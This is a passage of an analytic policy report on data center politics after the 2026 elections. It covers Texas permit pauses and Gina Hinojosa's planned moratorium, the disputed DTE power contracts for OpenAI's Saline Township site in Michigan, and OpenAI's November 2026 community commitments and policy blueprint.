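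Opinions differed on how much the pause would hurt. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy watchers doubted it would slow growth much because Abbott had given few details. Kearney and Crooks reported that the pause put tens of billions of dollars of projects in jeopardy and raised doubts about whether developers would get back hundreds of millions in grid deposits. These accounts can both be true, because a company that already has a connection loses little from a pause and may benefit if its competitors have to wait, but a developer with a deposit and no connection could lose a lot.

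### The September pause on permits

On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to TCEQ, which issues air pollution permits and the stormwater permits that construction sites need. This closed much of the earlier gap, since a data center that runs on its own gas engines needs an air permit. Abbott never declared a formal moratorium, but he wrote that TCEQ would issue no permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, the state's water planning agency, had finished their audits.

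TCEQ had trouble carrying out the order. In October the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency said it suspended them. It then shut down its whole automated filing system and required paper applications that its staff could check, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Hinojosa could run into the same problem, because ordering a halt doesn't stop a computer system from approving routine applications that no one reads.

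Hinojosa's campaign website had predicted that Abbott would lift the pause on November 4, the day after the election. He lifted it on Friday, November 13, when his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. By the following Monday, the agency was issuing permits again. The change became public on November 17.

That was a looser test than the one Abbott had set in September, when he argued that TCEQ needed the audit's findings before it could rule on applications. On November 5 ERCOT had told the PUC only that 93% of 465 projects had answered its questions, enough for a "statistically meaningful analysis". It will report its full findings on December 10, and the PUC will discuss them a week later. The notice to TCEQ, as The Gilmer Mirror described it, also concerned only ERCOT's work, not the water board's. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners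 to resign.

The August pause on grid connections may still be in force, since Abbott tied it to the completed audit.

### Hinojosa's six demands

In July Hinojosa called on Abbott to sign an emergency executive order stopping new data centers until the legislature met. On October 22 she said she would impose a moratorium herself as governor and keep it until legislators had passed laws to protect Texans. The new end date matters because she takes office a week after the legislature convenes, when a moratorium under her July proposal would already have ended.

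Her campaign listed what those laws should contain in *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026):

- Data center operators would have to hire skilled, licensed union workers.
- They could no longer use NDAs, a practice that OpenAI itself renounced on November 5.
- They would have to prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, including hidden costs for grid upgrades, transmission and new capacity.
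- Texas would stop subsidizing them.
- A water contract with a data center would become unenforceable if it threatened a community's supply.
- Communities would have a say in whether and how data centers come. Local officials could negotiate with developers or reject new projects, according to The Texas Tribune.

None of the demands is specific to OpenAI, and Republicans already share some of them. At a campaign stop on June 30, Abbott said of data centers, "We must eliminate the tax break they are getting." He also promised legislation for 2027 to regulate the industry, Fortune (2026) reported.

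Ending the subsidies would probably cost OpenAI's partners the most. At the state sales tax rate of 6.25%, the exemption saves a qualifying buyer $625 million on every $10 billion of eligible equipment. Companies replace AI chips every few years, so a repeal could raise costs even at a finished site like Abilene, unless legislators let existing data centers keep the exemption. Oracle and SoftBank own the chips, so they would pay the tax, but they could try to pass it on to OpenAI.

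The demand for proof about household bills could be the hardest to meet. Few large sites connected to the grid could pass if the law counted their effect on the market price of power, but many could if it counted only the cost of equipment. Generating power from gas on site would help the Shackelford County data center under either version, though a large buyer of gas can also push up fuel prices.

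The water clause is less of a threat to data centers with closed-loop cooling, which most of the original Stargate sites use. The union requirement would mainly affect sites that still have buildings to put up, so it would matter little in Abilene.

Local control would change Texas law the most. Hill County commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium that lasted 14 days. A developer with plans for more than 800 acres sued for $100 million, and the commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements, Courier Texas reported. The law firm K&L Gates concluded that the reversal supported the developer's argument that Texas counties can't stop data centers altogether, according to New Project Media's *Texas lawmakers exploring data center legislation options amidst rising opposition*. In Hood County, two attempts at a moratorium failed after a state lawmaker warned that commissioners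 were exceeding their authority, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June. Cities can zone, but a 2025 law, House Bill 2559, also restricts their use of moratoria.

Hinojosa's list doesn't include air pollution, although air permits are among the approvals she would halt. In August, Public Citizen (2026) asked a Texas House committee for much more action on air pollution, including an end to policies that encourage gas plants for data centers. Ending those policies would threaten the way OpenAI's partners power the Abilene and Shackelford County sites more directly than any of Hinojosa's six demands would.

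### What a governor could stop

Shortly before the election, Hinojosa told the Abilene television station KTAB that her moratorium would cover "any new permits". In the October video she had promised to halt all data center approvals, which could also include grid connections and changes to existing permits. The difference could matter much more to a developer with a half-built site than to one that has not started building.

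A data center in Texas needs approvals from several bodies, and the governor doesn't run any of them directly.

| Approval | Who grants it | Could a governor stop it alone? | OpenAI's three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the land | Cities, within their limits; counties have almost no zoning power | No | Past this stage |
| Stormwater permit for construction | TCEQ | Only if TCEQ complies or an emergency order survives in court | Needed before construction, so all three should have it; an expansion may need another |
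| Air permit for gas engines and generators | TCEQ | Only if TCEQ complies or an emergency order survives in court | Shackelford County has one for 620 engines; Abilene already runs partly on gas; Milam County may need more for its new plants |
| Grid connection | The local utility and ERCOT, under PUC rules | Only if the PUC and ERCOT comply or an emergency order survives in court | Abilene has one; Shackelford County relies on its own gas; Milam County may still need one |
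| Water supply | A local utility or water district | No | Abilene has it; the others need it before they open |
| Sales tax exemption | The comptroller, under state law | No, only the legislature can repeal it | A repeal could raise the cost of later chip purchases |

On the narrow reading, the moratorium would leave Abilene running and let construction continue elsewhere under existing permits. The Milam County site is the most at risk of the three because it may still need a grid connection or permits for its new power plants. OpenAI would also find it harder to expand any of the sites or start a fourth. Reece (2026), a Texas blogger who supports both Hinojosa and more AI construction, similarly wrote in *Post-election data centers* that her policy wouldn't immediately shut down everything under construction.

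Hinojosa may not have the power to impose even the narrow version. Abbott could halt permits with a letter largely because he had appointed the regulators he was writing to. TCEQ's three commissioners and the PUC's five serve staggered six-year terms. The Texas constitution lets governors remove only their own appointees, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so Hinojosa will inherit Abbott's appointees.

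Martin and Baddour (2026) pointed out in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* that the new leaders can appoint new environmental regulators. But Hinojosa first needs a vacancy, and then the consent of the Republican-controlled Senate.

She could instead issue the kind of emergency executive order she urged Abbott to sign in July, when she said he "has the power to do it today". Such an order would probably rely on the state's disaster law, which gives a governor's orders the force of law and lets the governor suspend some agency rules. The law's definition of a disaster includes drought and energy emergencies, so she could argue that the law applies. But a disaster declaration expires after 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it.

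A court challenge seems more likely than it was under Abbott. His permit pause lasted less than eight weeks, and developers had good reason to expect it to end soon after the election. Hinojosa's moratorium would have no fixed end, and the Hill County case showed that developers will sue when a delay threatens their contracts. They could argue that state law entitles them to a permit when their application meets the law's requirements.

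Hinojosa herself has pointed to the weakness of acting without the legislature. In August her campaign said in *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026) that a governor's guidelines "aren't laws" and asked what would happen when companies didn't comply. An executive order is stronger than guidelines, but it can't repeal a tax exemption or give a county zoning power.

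### The legislature and its calendar

Texas can adopt Hinojosa's demands only with some Republican support, because its House is Democratic but its Senate is Republican. The regular session starts on January 12, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

The session can last 140 days, until May 31. Legislators normally can't pass bills in the first 60 days, but a governor can declare a subject an emergency and let them vote on it sooner. Most new laws take effect about 90 days after the session ends, in late August, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date.

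The moratorium might last from several weeks to four or five months if Hinojosa lifted it as soon as a law passed, but it could last more than seven months if she waited for the law to take effect. If the two chambers failed to agree on a law, they would have to wait for the next regular session in January 2029, unless she called special sessions, which can last up to 30 days each.

Even a seven-month halt would have little effect on OpenAI's capacity in 2027, because a site that still needed its first permit in January could hardly be running by December anyway. The halt would mostly delay sites planned for 2028 and later.

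The moratorium also gives Hinojosa bargaining power, because Republican senators who want construction to resume would have a reason to pass legislation. Negotiations would naturally start with the areas where she and Abbott agreed. Ending the sales tax exemption and making data centers pay their own grid costs both look achievable. A union requirement looks much less likely in a Republican Senate. Local control is harder to predict. The Republican-controlled legislature restricted city moratoria in 2025, but many of the residents now asking for a say live in Republican districts.

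Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, raised the possibility that the new governor would extend Abbott's halt. She can no longer do that for environmental permits, because TCEQ will have been back to normal reviews for about nine weeks when she takes office on January 19. A moratorium on new permits wouldn't cancel those issued in the meantime. Developers therefore have good reason to file quickly, and those that get their permits before her inauguration will have less need for a deal in the legislature.

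### How the industry and Hinojosa have responded

The Data Center Coalition said after the election that its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index. President Trump said he would work with states that want the projects. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had been exploring sites in Texas, wrote on X that data centers in space looked "pretty appealing right now".

Financial analysts took the threat more seriously. Bickerton reported that a Baird Equity Research study found a moratorium on approvals or construction could hurt Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Oracle's exposure matters to OpenAI because Oracle supplies the chips in Abilene and Shackelford County. Morgan Stanley's list of the developers most exposed to Texas included MARA Holdings and Galaxy Digital, but none of the companies building OpenAI's three sites.

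Hinojosa doesn't appear to have taken any new steps since TCEQ resumed issuing permits. Mesa reported none on November 28, by which time *Newsweek* had asked Hinojosa's transition team for comment.

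## Michigan: a disputed power contract in Saline Township

Michigan Democrats are divided over OpenAI's data center in Saline Township. Governor Gretchen Whitmer promoted the 1.4 GW project, which Related Digital is building, while Attorney General Dana Nessel has asked a court to throw out the state's approval of the project's power contracts. Term limits require both to leave office on January 1, 2027.

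### The township refused, then settled

Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,200 people near Ann Arbor, decided on the project first because it controls zoning. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the project. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, or unfairly limiting what owners can build on their land, according to The Livingston Post's *Data center developer takes a small Michigan farming community to court*.

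The board backed down within three weeks, and everyone except Supervisor Jim Marion approved a settlement, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, said in WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) that the vote "was not a choice between do we want it or not", because the trustees also had to consider what a lawsuit could do to the township.

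The deal became a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge signs and a court can enforce. It provides $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community investment, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The company must also fix neighbors' wells if its operations dry them out, and about 200 acres of the site will stay wetland, open space and farmland.

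Residents have tried to undo the settlement. Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, argued that the township had broken the state's Open Meetings Act by not voting on the settlement in public. Planet Detroit reported that a county judge refused to let her join the case and that she and other residents filed a separate complaint on January 28, 2026. The township board later voted 5–0 to restore the land's agricultural zoning. The Sun Times News reported that the board's lawyer said the change would not stop the data center but could make a different industrial project there harder to approve.

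### What the power contracts contain

OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced the project on October 30, 2025. Whitmer called it the largest investment in Michigan's history and said it would create 2,500 union construction jobs and 450 permanent jobs on site. The next day DTE, the local electric utility, asked the state to approve two contracts, one for power and one for batteries.

OpenAI didn't sign either contract. DTE's customer is Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, so Green Chile would still owe DTE money if OpenAI stopped using the site.

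DTE heavily redacted the contracts before releasing them. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025), in which the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, summarized its decision.

| Term | Saline Township contracts | DTE's standard terms for large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,383 MW | 1 MW or more |
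| Length of power contract | At least 19 years | 5 years |
| Minimum payment | 80% of contracted demand | 50–60% |
| Payment for leaving early | Up to 10 years of minimum payments | None stated |
| Batteries | 1,383 MW, which the customer funds over 15 years | None |

The power contract lasts at least seven years longer than Ohio's rule for large data centers can require, though its minimum payment is slightly lower. Green Chile Ventures would pay for about 1,106 MW even if the computers sat idle. But the exit payment wouldn't always cover the rest of the contract. If the site closed after five years, 14 years would remain and the payment would cover at most ten of them.

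The commission tried to close that gap by making DTE, rather than its other customers, responsible for any cost of serving the site that the utility couldn't recover from Green Chile Ventures. It also required DTE to curtail the data center before cutting off anyone else in a power emergency.

DTE accepted the conditions on January 15, 2026, but reworded them. Its letter said the customer's "aggregate revenues" would cover the costs of serving it, according to WHMI's *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts*. Nessel objected that this promised only that revenues would cover costs by the end of 19 years. A contract can meet that condition and still lose money in its early years, when other customers might have to cover the shortfall.

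In a March 27 order, the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) maintained that its conditions still applied to the battery contract, and approved the first 332 MW of batteries at three sites elsewhere in the state. DTE put their cost at $14.40 per kilowatt per month, or about $57 million a year. If the remaining batteries are priced at the same rate, Green Chile Ventures would pay around $240 million a year for batteries alone.

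### Approval without a contested case

The main legal dispute is about how the commission reviewed the contracts. DTE asked for *ex parte* approval, which lets the commission decide without a trial-like hearing. Michigan law allows this only if the decision won't raise customers' rates or cost of service. In a contested case, Nessel's office and consumer groups could have examined the full contracts and tested DTE's evidence.

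Nessel asked for a contested case on November 6, 2025. Two Democratic legislators, Senator Jeff Irwin and Representative Morgan Foreman, joined her roundtable later that month on the need for one. Whitmer opposed her in a public comment to the commission. She argued that companies would build data centers somewhere anyway and that Michigan should try to benefit, according to The Sun Times News.

DTE had said the contracts could be canceled if regulators didn't approve them by December 5. Nessel called this a "manufactured timeline" meant to rush the decision. The date passed without a cancellation, and DTE told investors that day that it expected approval on December 18, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The deadline was evidently less firm than DTE had suggested, although the companies may have agreed to extend it.

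All three commissioners approved the contracts on December 18. Whitmer had appointed each of them, and the chair, Dan Scripps, is a former Democratic state legislator. Scripps said the commission had reviewed all the redacted material, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The commission also said it routinely approves contracts with single customers this way, including recent ones for Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan.

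Nessel said that officials of both parties had urged the commission to slow down and that it had received more than 5,500 public comments (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application*, 2025).

Nessel petitioned for a rehearing in January and asked the commission to reopen the case in February. The commissioners rejected both requests on March 27, again unanimously. She appealed in April and filed her main brief on August 6. The Michigan Environmental Council, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club have brought their own appeal, and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association has brought another.

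According to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026), DTE's own filings projected a rate increase for at least one category of customer. This is Nessel's most important argument because, if the court agrees, the commission may have had no legal right to skip the hearing, even if the project saves DTE's customers money as a group. Nessel also argues that DTE left out transmission costs and that the commission had refused fast-track treatment for a similar but cheaper request.

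She wants the court to cancel the approval and send the contracts back for a contested case. That would not necessarily end the project, because the commission could hold the hearing and approve the same contracts again. It could also demand better terms, which the companies might accept rather than abandon a half-built site.

### What the public record can settle

OpenAI argues that the project protects DTE's other customers because it uses DTE's existing power supply, pays for the new batteries, and contributes to the fixed costs of the grid. Nessel responds that nobody outside the commission and the companies can check whether these protections are adequate.

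The public record supports OpenAI on who is supposed to pay for the batteries, since the contract assigns the whole cost to Green Chile Ventures. But the March order left the method of recovering that cost to later rate cases, in which the commission sets what customers pay, so the arrangement will first be tested after the batteries start operating. DTE expects that to happen by mid-2027.

The claim about existing supply is harder to judge. Batteries store electricity but don't generate it, so DTE's plants would have to run more often or DTE would have to buy more power. DTE says it has enough capacity. When the commission approved the contracts, it told DTE to compare, in its next long-term plan, the resources it would need with and without the data center. That comparison would have been more useful before the vote.

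The expected saving also rests on DTE's own figures. The commission's summary put the net benefit to other customers at about $300 million without saying over what period, while DTE advertised about $300 million a year. The annual figure seems more likely, because DTE later said that two data center contracts would contribute nearly $9 billion through 2045, or roughly $500 million a year. An annual saving of $300 million would average about $130 for each of DTE's roughly 2.3 million electric customers.

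That would be a substantial benefit, but customers' bills might not fall. According to The Sun Times News, DTE had recently won a separate $242.4 million rate increase, which would cancel out most of a $300 million saving. The company has offered not to file another rate request until at least 2028 if the Saline Township site opens on time and regulators grant its other approvals. Customers would benefit from the delay, but the offer also gives them a financial stake in a project whose terms they can't read.

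Public documents don't prove the critics right about costs either. Nessel has called the contracts "likely damaging", but she hasn't seen the unredacted terms and can't show that they will raise bills. Her complaint about secrecy is better supported. The public knows that the contracts require collateral, and Scripps said they don't assume the customer will remain solvent, according to Energy Connects' *Oracle and OpenAI Win Michigan Approval to Power New Data Center* (2025). But Nessel wants a hearing to establish, among other things, whether the collateral would cover a bankruptcy early in the contract.

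### Construction and the tax break

The lawsuits have not stopped construction. The state's environmental agency granted air and wetland permits in January 2026, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. By late April the developers had secured financing and said major construction was well under way. Whitmer attended the official groundbreaking on June 1, and progressives heavily criticized her for it. DTE expects the site to start operating by the end of 2027.

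The reported cost has risen from $7 billion in December 2025 to $16 billion at the groundbreaking and more than $43 billion in July. Much of the increase is probably for computing equipment, since the July figure is close to what executives say a gigawatt of computing capacity costs.

The higher value made a proposed 12-year local tax break much more expensive. The request had grown to $147 million a year (Gardner, 2026, *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*). In July the township approved a break about one-ninth that size (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*). That implies savings of roughly $16 million a year for the project, more than the $14 million the settlement set aside for fire services, farmland and the community.

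### What the elections changed

Jocelyn Benson, the Democratic secretary of state, will succeed Whitmer. She beat the Republican John James by nearly 11 percentage points, and Democrats won full control of the legislature, according to The Mining Journal's *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor’s race* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, rallied in front of the Saline Township site during the summer, and James spoke there in October.

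The project is awkward for Benson because her husband, Ryan Friedrichs, is a vice president at The Related Companies, Related Digital's parent, and worked on bringing the data center to the township. After criticism, he said he would take a new role and stop working on Michigan projects, BridgeDetroit reported. Benson's campaign and the company had also promised that he would recuse himself from projects before the state if she won. Those promises don't keep Benson from making decisions that affect his employer.

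Benson can't replace the commission at once because its three members, all Whitmer appointees, serve staggered six-year terms. The legislature could act sooner by narrowing the exemption that let DTE avoid a contested case. Such a law would be easiest to apply to future contracts, since DTE and Green Chile Ventures could sue if legislators tried to rewrite theirs. Democratic control doesn't guarantee that it would pass, since Whitmer and Nessel, both Democrats, have treated this project differently.

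Voters also approved Proposal 2, which restricts campaign contributions from certain regulated utilities and government contractors, according to Law360's *Mich. Voters Approve Limits On Utility Campaign Donations*. The measure could weaken utilities' influence over future legislation but doesn't affect the Saline Township contracts. Utilities have challenged it in court, and the state responded in early December.

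The dispute has spread to a Google data center in Van Buren Township. The commission approved DTE's contracts for the 1 GW site, and Nessel asked for a rehearing in late October. She had warned in April that the Saline Township contracts would set a precedent.

Local opposition has had more success in Augusta Township, where voters rejected rezoning for a data center in August. *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that the developer of Google's Van Buren site is now exploring another project there. Saline Township's residents never got such a vote because their project went ahead through a court settlement.

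The Court of Appeals doesn't appear to have ruled on the Saline Township contracts yet. Nessel's successor will have to decide whether to continue her appeal, but the environmental groups can pursue theirs either way. If they win, a contested case could take months, and the data center may be close to opening by then.

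## OpenAI's commitments of November 5

On November 5 OpenAI published the National Community Compact, a set of promises to the communities that will host its data centers, and the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a set of rules it wants governments to impose on the whole industry. The Compact wouldn't have helped Saline Township, because it covers only future sites that OpenAI owns and operates. Even where the Compact applies, residents can't enforce most of it unless a county, a regulator or a utility makes the same terms binding.

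### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI will write a "local compact" for each site, combining terms specific to that community with commitments common to all sites. The table lists the common commitments from OpenAI's announcement, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) quoted at length.

| Commitment | What would break it | Who could check | Who could enforce it |
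|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of electricity and of the infrastructure that serves the site | Other customers pay for part of a line, substation or plant that the site needs | The state utility commission and consumer advocates | The commission, when it sets rates |
| Provide financial assurances before major spending begins | The utility builds without security, or the security doesn't cover its losses | The utility and the commission | The utility, by drawing on the security |
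| Write a water plan and prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling | A site has no plan, or OpenAI ignores low-water options | Residents and the local water supplier | The water supplier or the state, through a contract or permit |
| Publish each site's water and electricity use | Figures are missing or false | The utilities that read the meters | Nobody, unless a law or permit requires the figures |
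| Publish construction plans and independent noise studies | A study is late or missing, or its author isn't independent | Residents | The county, but only if it has made the studies a condition of approval |
| Use no NDAs with public officials, apart from narrow exceptions | An official signs an NDA that goes beyond the exceptions | Officials, and journalists through records requests | Nobody, unless the state restricts such NDAs |
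| Publish job forecasts and report yearly on hiring and apprenticeships | A forecast or report is missing or false | Unions and training providers | A government that ties a tax break to hiring |
| Involve residents early, provide a local contact and report yearly on progress | OpenAI fixes its plans first, or stops reporting | Residents | Nobody, unless the county signs the local compact as a contract |

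The promise to pay for electricity and infrastructure matters most for household bills, but its meaning is open to dispute. In the earlier example of a utility that spends $100 million a year on upgrades, OpenAI would have to pay the full $100 million rather than $60 million. If other customers share a line, however, the parties could disagree about how much of the work was "needed to serve" OpenAI. The promise also covers only OpenAI's own costs, not its effect on market prices.

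The financial assurances are probably the easiest commitment to enforce. If OpenAI canceled a project, a utility that held a letter of credit could collect from the bank without first winning a lawsuit. But the commitment doesn't specify the size, form or duration of the assurances. It also doesn't define "major spending", although the spending that matters to ratepayers is the utility's.

Those details matter because OpenAI's ability to pay depends on its growth. OpenAI plans to fund its Pike County lease from the revenue and cash flow of a growing business and from capital raised from investors. A guarantee from OpenAI alone would be worth least after a fall in demand for AI, which is when ratepayers would most need it.

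Several other commitments require OpenAI to publish information but not to meet a standard. It will report how much water and electricity each site uses without setting a maximum for either. If a noise study found that the fans keep neighbors awake, OpenAI would only have to publish the study. The information is still useful, because a county can write a better noise limit or water contract with measurements from a similar site than with only a developer's estimate.

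In its announcement, OpenAI committed to completing the noise studies "before operations begin", by which time the walls and fans are already in place. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that OpenAI would share construction plans and noise projections before construction starts. Both accounts can be right if the projections come first and the studies follow. The projections would help neighbors more, because moving a fan on a drawing is much cheaper than moving one on a finished roof.

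The NDA commitment has exceptions for security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The last exception could be broad, because even a buyer's name is competitively sensitive while the buyer is looking for land. *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) also described a weaker promise, that OpenAI won't require officials to sign an NDA as a condition of talks, which would still let an official sign one voluntarily.

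The commitment also doesn't cover a private utility's contracts. In Saline Township, Attorney General Nessel couldn't see terms that DTE had redacted from its power contracts, and a ban on NDAs with public officials wouldn't have revealed them.

OpenAI doesn't promise a minimum number of jobs or a share for local residents, so it could miss its jobs forecast without breaking the commitment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the sites would provide ongoing work because their hardware needs updating every three to five years (Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers*). That's plausible for a site with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, though crews who travel between data centers could do much of the work. The hiring reports would help show how much of it goes to local residents if they counted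 local and visiting workers separately.

OpenAI also promised to consult residents early enough to "ensure their input shapes project plans". None of the common commitments requires it to drop a project that a local board or a referendum rejects. Two days earlier, voters in Janesville and Grove City had given themselves the power to reject large projects. OpenAI also promised to invest in priorities that residents help select, but it set no minimum amount. As examples, it gave its spending on school meals in Effingham County, Georgia, and childcare in Pike County, Ohio.

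### Which sites the Compact leaves out

The Compact leaves out the seven original Stargate sites and the Pike County project, all of which rely on partners to own or operate them. Even if Effingham County qualifies, the Compact would cover at most about 15% of the nine sites' planned capacity.

The commitments also don't cover capacity that OpenAI rents, including a Microsoft data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which OpenAI described in January as its latest AI campus, and the sites where TensorWave will serve OpenAI.

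Leasing a new site therefore exempts OpenAI from the commitments there, whatever its reason for leasing. It has mostly leased so far, which lets its partners raise the money for construction. If that continues, the Compact will apply to few places. OpenAI could fix much of this by writing the same terms into its leases, since a developer that wants a 20-year tenant has good reason to agree. But it doesn't promise to do so in the common commitments.

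To show what communities could gain, Lehane cited the 2,500 long-term jobs expected in southern Ohio, with an average salary of $80,000, Seetharaman reported. But those jobs would be in Pike County, which the Compact doesn't cover. Residents there may still get similar terms, because OpenAI had already promised to work with them on a separate Ohio Community Compact.

### What is new since January

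OpenAI's January pledges, called Stargate Community, covered more sites but were less specific.

| Subject | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Every Stargate site | Future sites that OpenAI owns and operates |
| Electricity | OpenAI pays its own way so that its operations don't raise residents' prices | OpenAI pays the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure that serves it |
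| Canceled projects | No specific pledge | Financial assurances |
| Water | Priority for closed-loop or low-water cooling | The same priority, plus a plan and usage figures for each site |
| Noise | No specific pledge | Independent studies before opening and every year afterward |
| NDAs | No specific pledge | None with public officials, apart from the exceptions |
| Jobs | Training academies and contact with unions | Job forecasts, work with unions and training providers, and yearly reports |
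| Local terms | A plan for each site | A local compact, a permanent contact and yearly progress reports |

The January pledge on electricity was stronger in one respect. In January, OpenAI promised that its operations wouldn't increase residents' prices, whereas in November it promised to pay its own costs. If OpenAI paid all of a data center's bills but the center pushed up the market price of power, the company would break the January pledge but not the November one.

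EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reported that the new commitments extend the work begun in January, so they don't appear to replace the older pledges. People near partner-run sites can still cite the January wording, although it would be hard to prove that one data center raised their bills.

OpenAI had already pledged in January to work with utilities on ways to reduce its power consumption when the grid is under stress. Deutscher reported in November that OpenAI will scale back its data centers' power use when demand is particularly high. OpenAI's announcement didn't list this among its commitments for every site, so how binding it is will depend on each power contract.

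### How Microsoft's pledge compares

In January, a week before OpenAI did the same, Microsoft promised to pay for its own power. It said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its AI data centers' rates high enough to fully cover new generation, transmission and grid upgrades, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Microsoft also pledged to invest in replenishing water, Ramesh reported.

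The practical advantage of Microsoft's approach to electricity is that once a regulator approves a rate, the utility has to charge it and Microsoft has to pay it. The weakness is that regulators must first agree and calculate the costs correctly. The two approaches can also work together. OpenAI said in January that in Port Washington, its partners were covering the whole investment in power infrastructure through a dedicated rate from the local utility.

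Microsoft went further on subsidies too. It said it wouldn't ask local governments for property tax breaks, something OpenAI's common commitments don't rule out.

Microsoft's promises also apply to the data centers it builds for OpenAI. Residents of Mount Pleasant can therefore hold Microsoft to its word, even though OpenAI's Compact doesn't cover them.

Google and Anthropic have made similar pledges on electricity, Deutscher reported, so by November it was fairly standard for large AI companies to promise to pay for their own power. OpenAI's limits on NDAs and its yearly noise studies seem to be less common, and they address complaints that money for the grid can't resolve.

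### How a community could make the promises binding

A promise on a company's website isn't normally a contract with the people who live near its buildings. Saline Township's board never wanted the data center, but the township is better protected because the developer's promises there are in a consent judgment that a court can enforce.

A county with zoning power could get similar protection by signing the local compact as a development agreement, or by making its terms a condition of approval. A utility commission could require a minimum payment and a guarantee in the power contract, and a state could make water and noise reports a condition of a permit. All of these measures work best while OpenAI still needs approval. The common commitments leave open whether the local compacts will be signed contracts or just published statements.

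Without a contract, the main penalty for breaking a promise is a worse reputation. That gives OpenAI an incentive to keep its promises in its first few counties, because it will want to build in others. The incentive would weaken if the company stopped expanding or ran short of money, which is also when its neighbors would most need it to keep its financial promises. OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments need the support of federal, state and local rules, according to EconoTimes.

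### The Policy Blueprint

Many of the Blueprint's proposals would turn the Compact's promises into law for every developer. They matter most for the sites the Compact leaves out, because a state law would also bind Oracle, Vantage and SB Energy.

OpenAI wants state utility commissions to require financial protections from large electricity customers in case they delay, shrink or cancel a project. Ohio already addresses part of this problem by requiring a minimum payment from data centers on AEP's system, so the proposal would largely spread an existing idea to other states. OpenAI also proposes industry-wide limits on NDAs, along with public reports on water, energy, noise and hiring. It asks developers to share purchasing plans early so local suppliers can compete, and asks employers to use hiring forecasts to help train residents.

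Under the proposal for flexible grid connections, data centers could connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when demand peaks. *Power Access for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that utilities plan for a peak in total demand that rarely occurs. Suppose a data center asks for 1,000 MW on a grid that has only 700 MW to spare on its worst day. The utility would normally have to build enough new equipment to supply the other 300 MW, which can take years. If the data center agreed to cut its use by 300 MW during the few hours of peak demand, the utility could connect it without the upgrade.

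CSIS also points out that when a site has its own generators and batteries, grid studies add them to the worst-case load instead of treating them as a way to reduce it. Counting them as a reduction could save ratepayers money and get OpenAI connected sooner. But the utility needs a dependable way to reduce the site's draw from the grid, or other customers bear the risk of a shortage. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agreement in Effingham County lets Georgia Power cut the power it delivers by up to 1,000 MW.

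OpenAI also wants Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity, which Republicans in Congress scaled back in 2025. Both changes could lower electricity costs for households, but taxpayers would fund the incentives, and OpenAI would benefit as one of the country's largest buyers of new power.

OpenAI proposes that governments publish the terms of local tax breaks, attach measurable commitments to them and recover some of the money if a developer falls short. The Saline Township tax break, for example, is worth roughly $16 million a year, or about $36,000 for each of the 450 permanent jobs that Governor Whitmer announced. If only half of those jobs appeared, a proportional rule would let the township take back $8 million a year. That would protect the public against broken promises, but not against a deal that was too generous from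 the start.

The Blueprint would impose costs on OpenAI's competitors that OpenAI has already accepted at some sites, and it would provide benefits that OpenAI wants. Legislators don't need to reject it for that reason, since ratepayers need protection from every developer. But they can adopt the cost rules and reporting requirements without the tax incentives, and they don't have to accept OpenAI's definition of a fair guarantee.

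### Where OpenAI and the winning Democrats disagree

OpenAI and many of the winning Democrats agree that data centers should pay their own grid costs and that officials shouldn't have to keep projects secret. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has made demands that overlap with both positions, but the proof she wants about household bills could be a much stricter requirement than a promise to pay grid costs.

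OpenAI and Hinojosa differ more on labor, water and local control. OpenAI promises to work with unions on training, publish a water plan and consult communities. Hinojosa wants to require union workers, make a water contract unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply, and let communities refuse a project.

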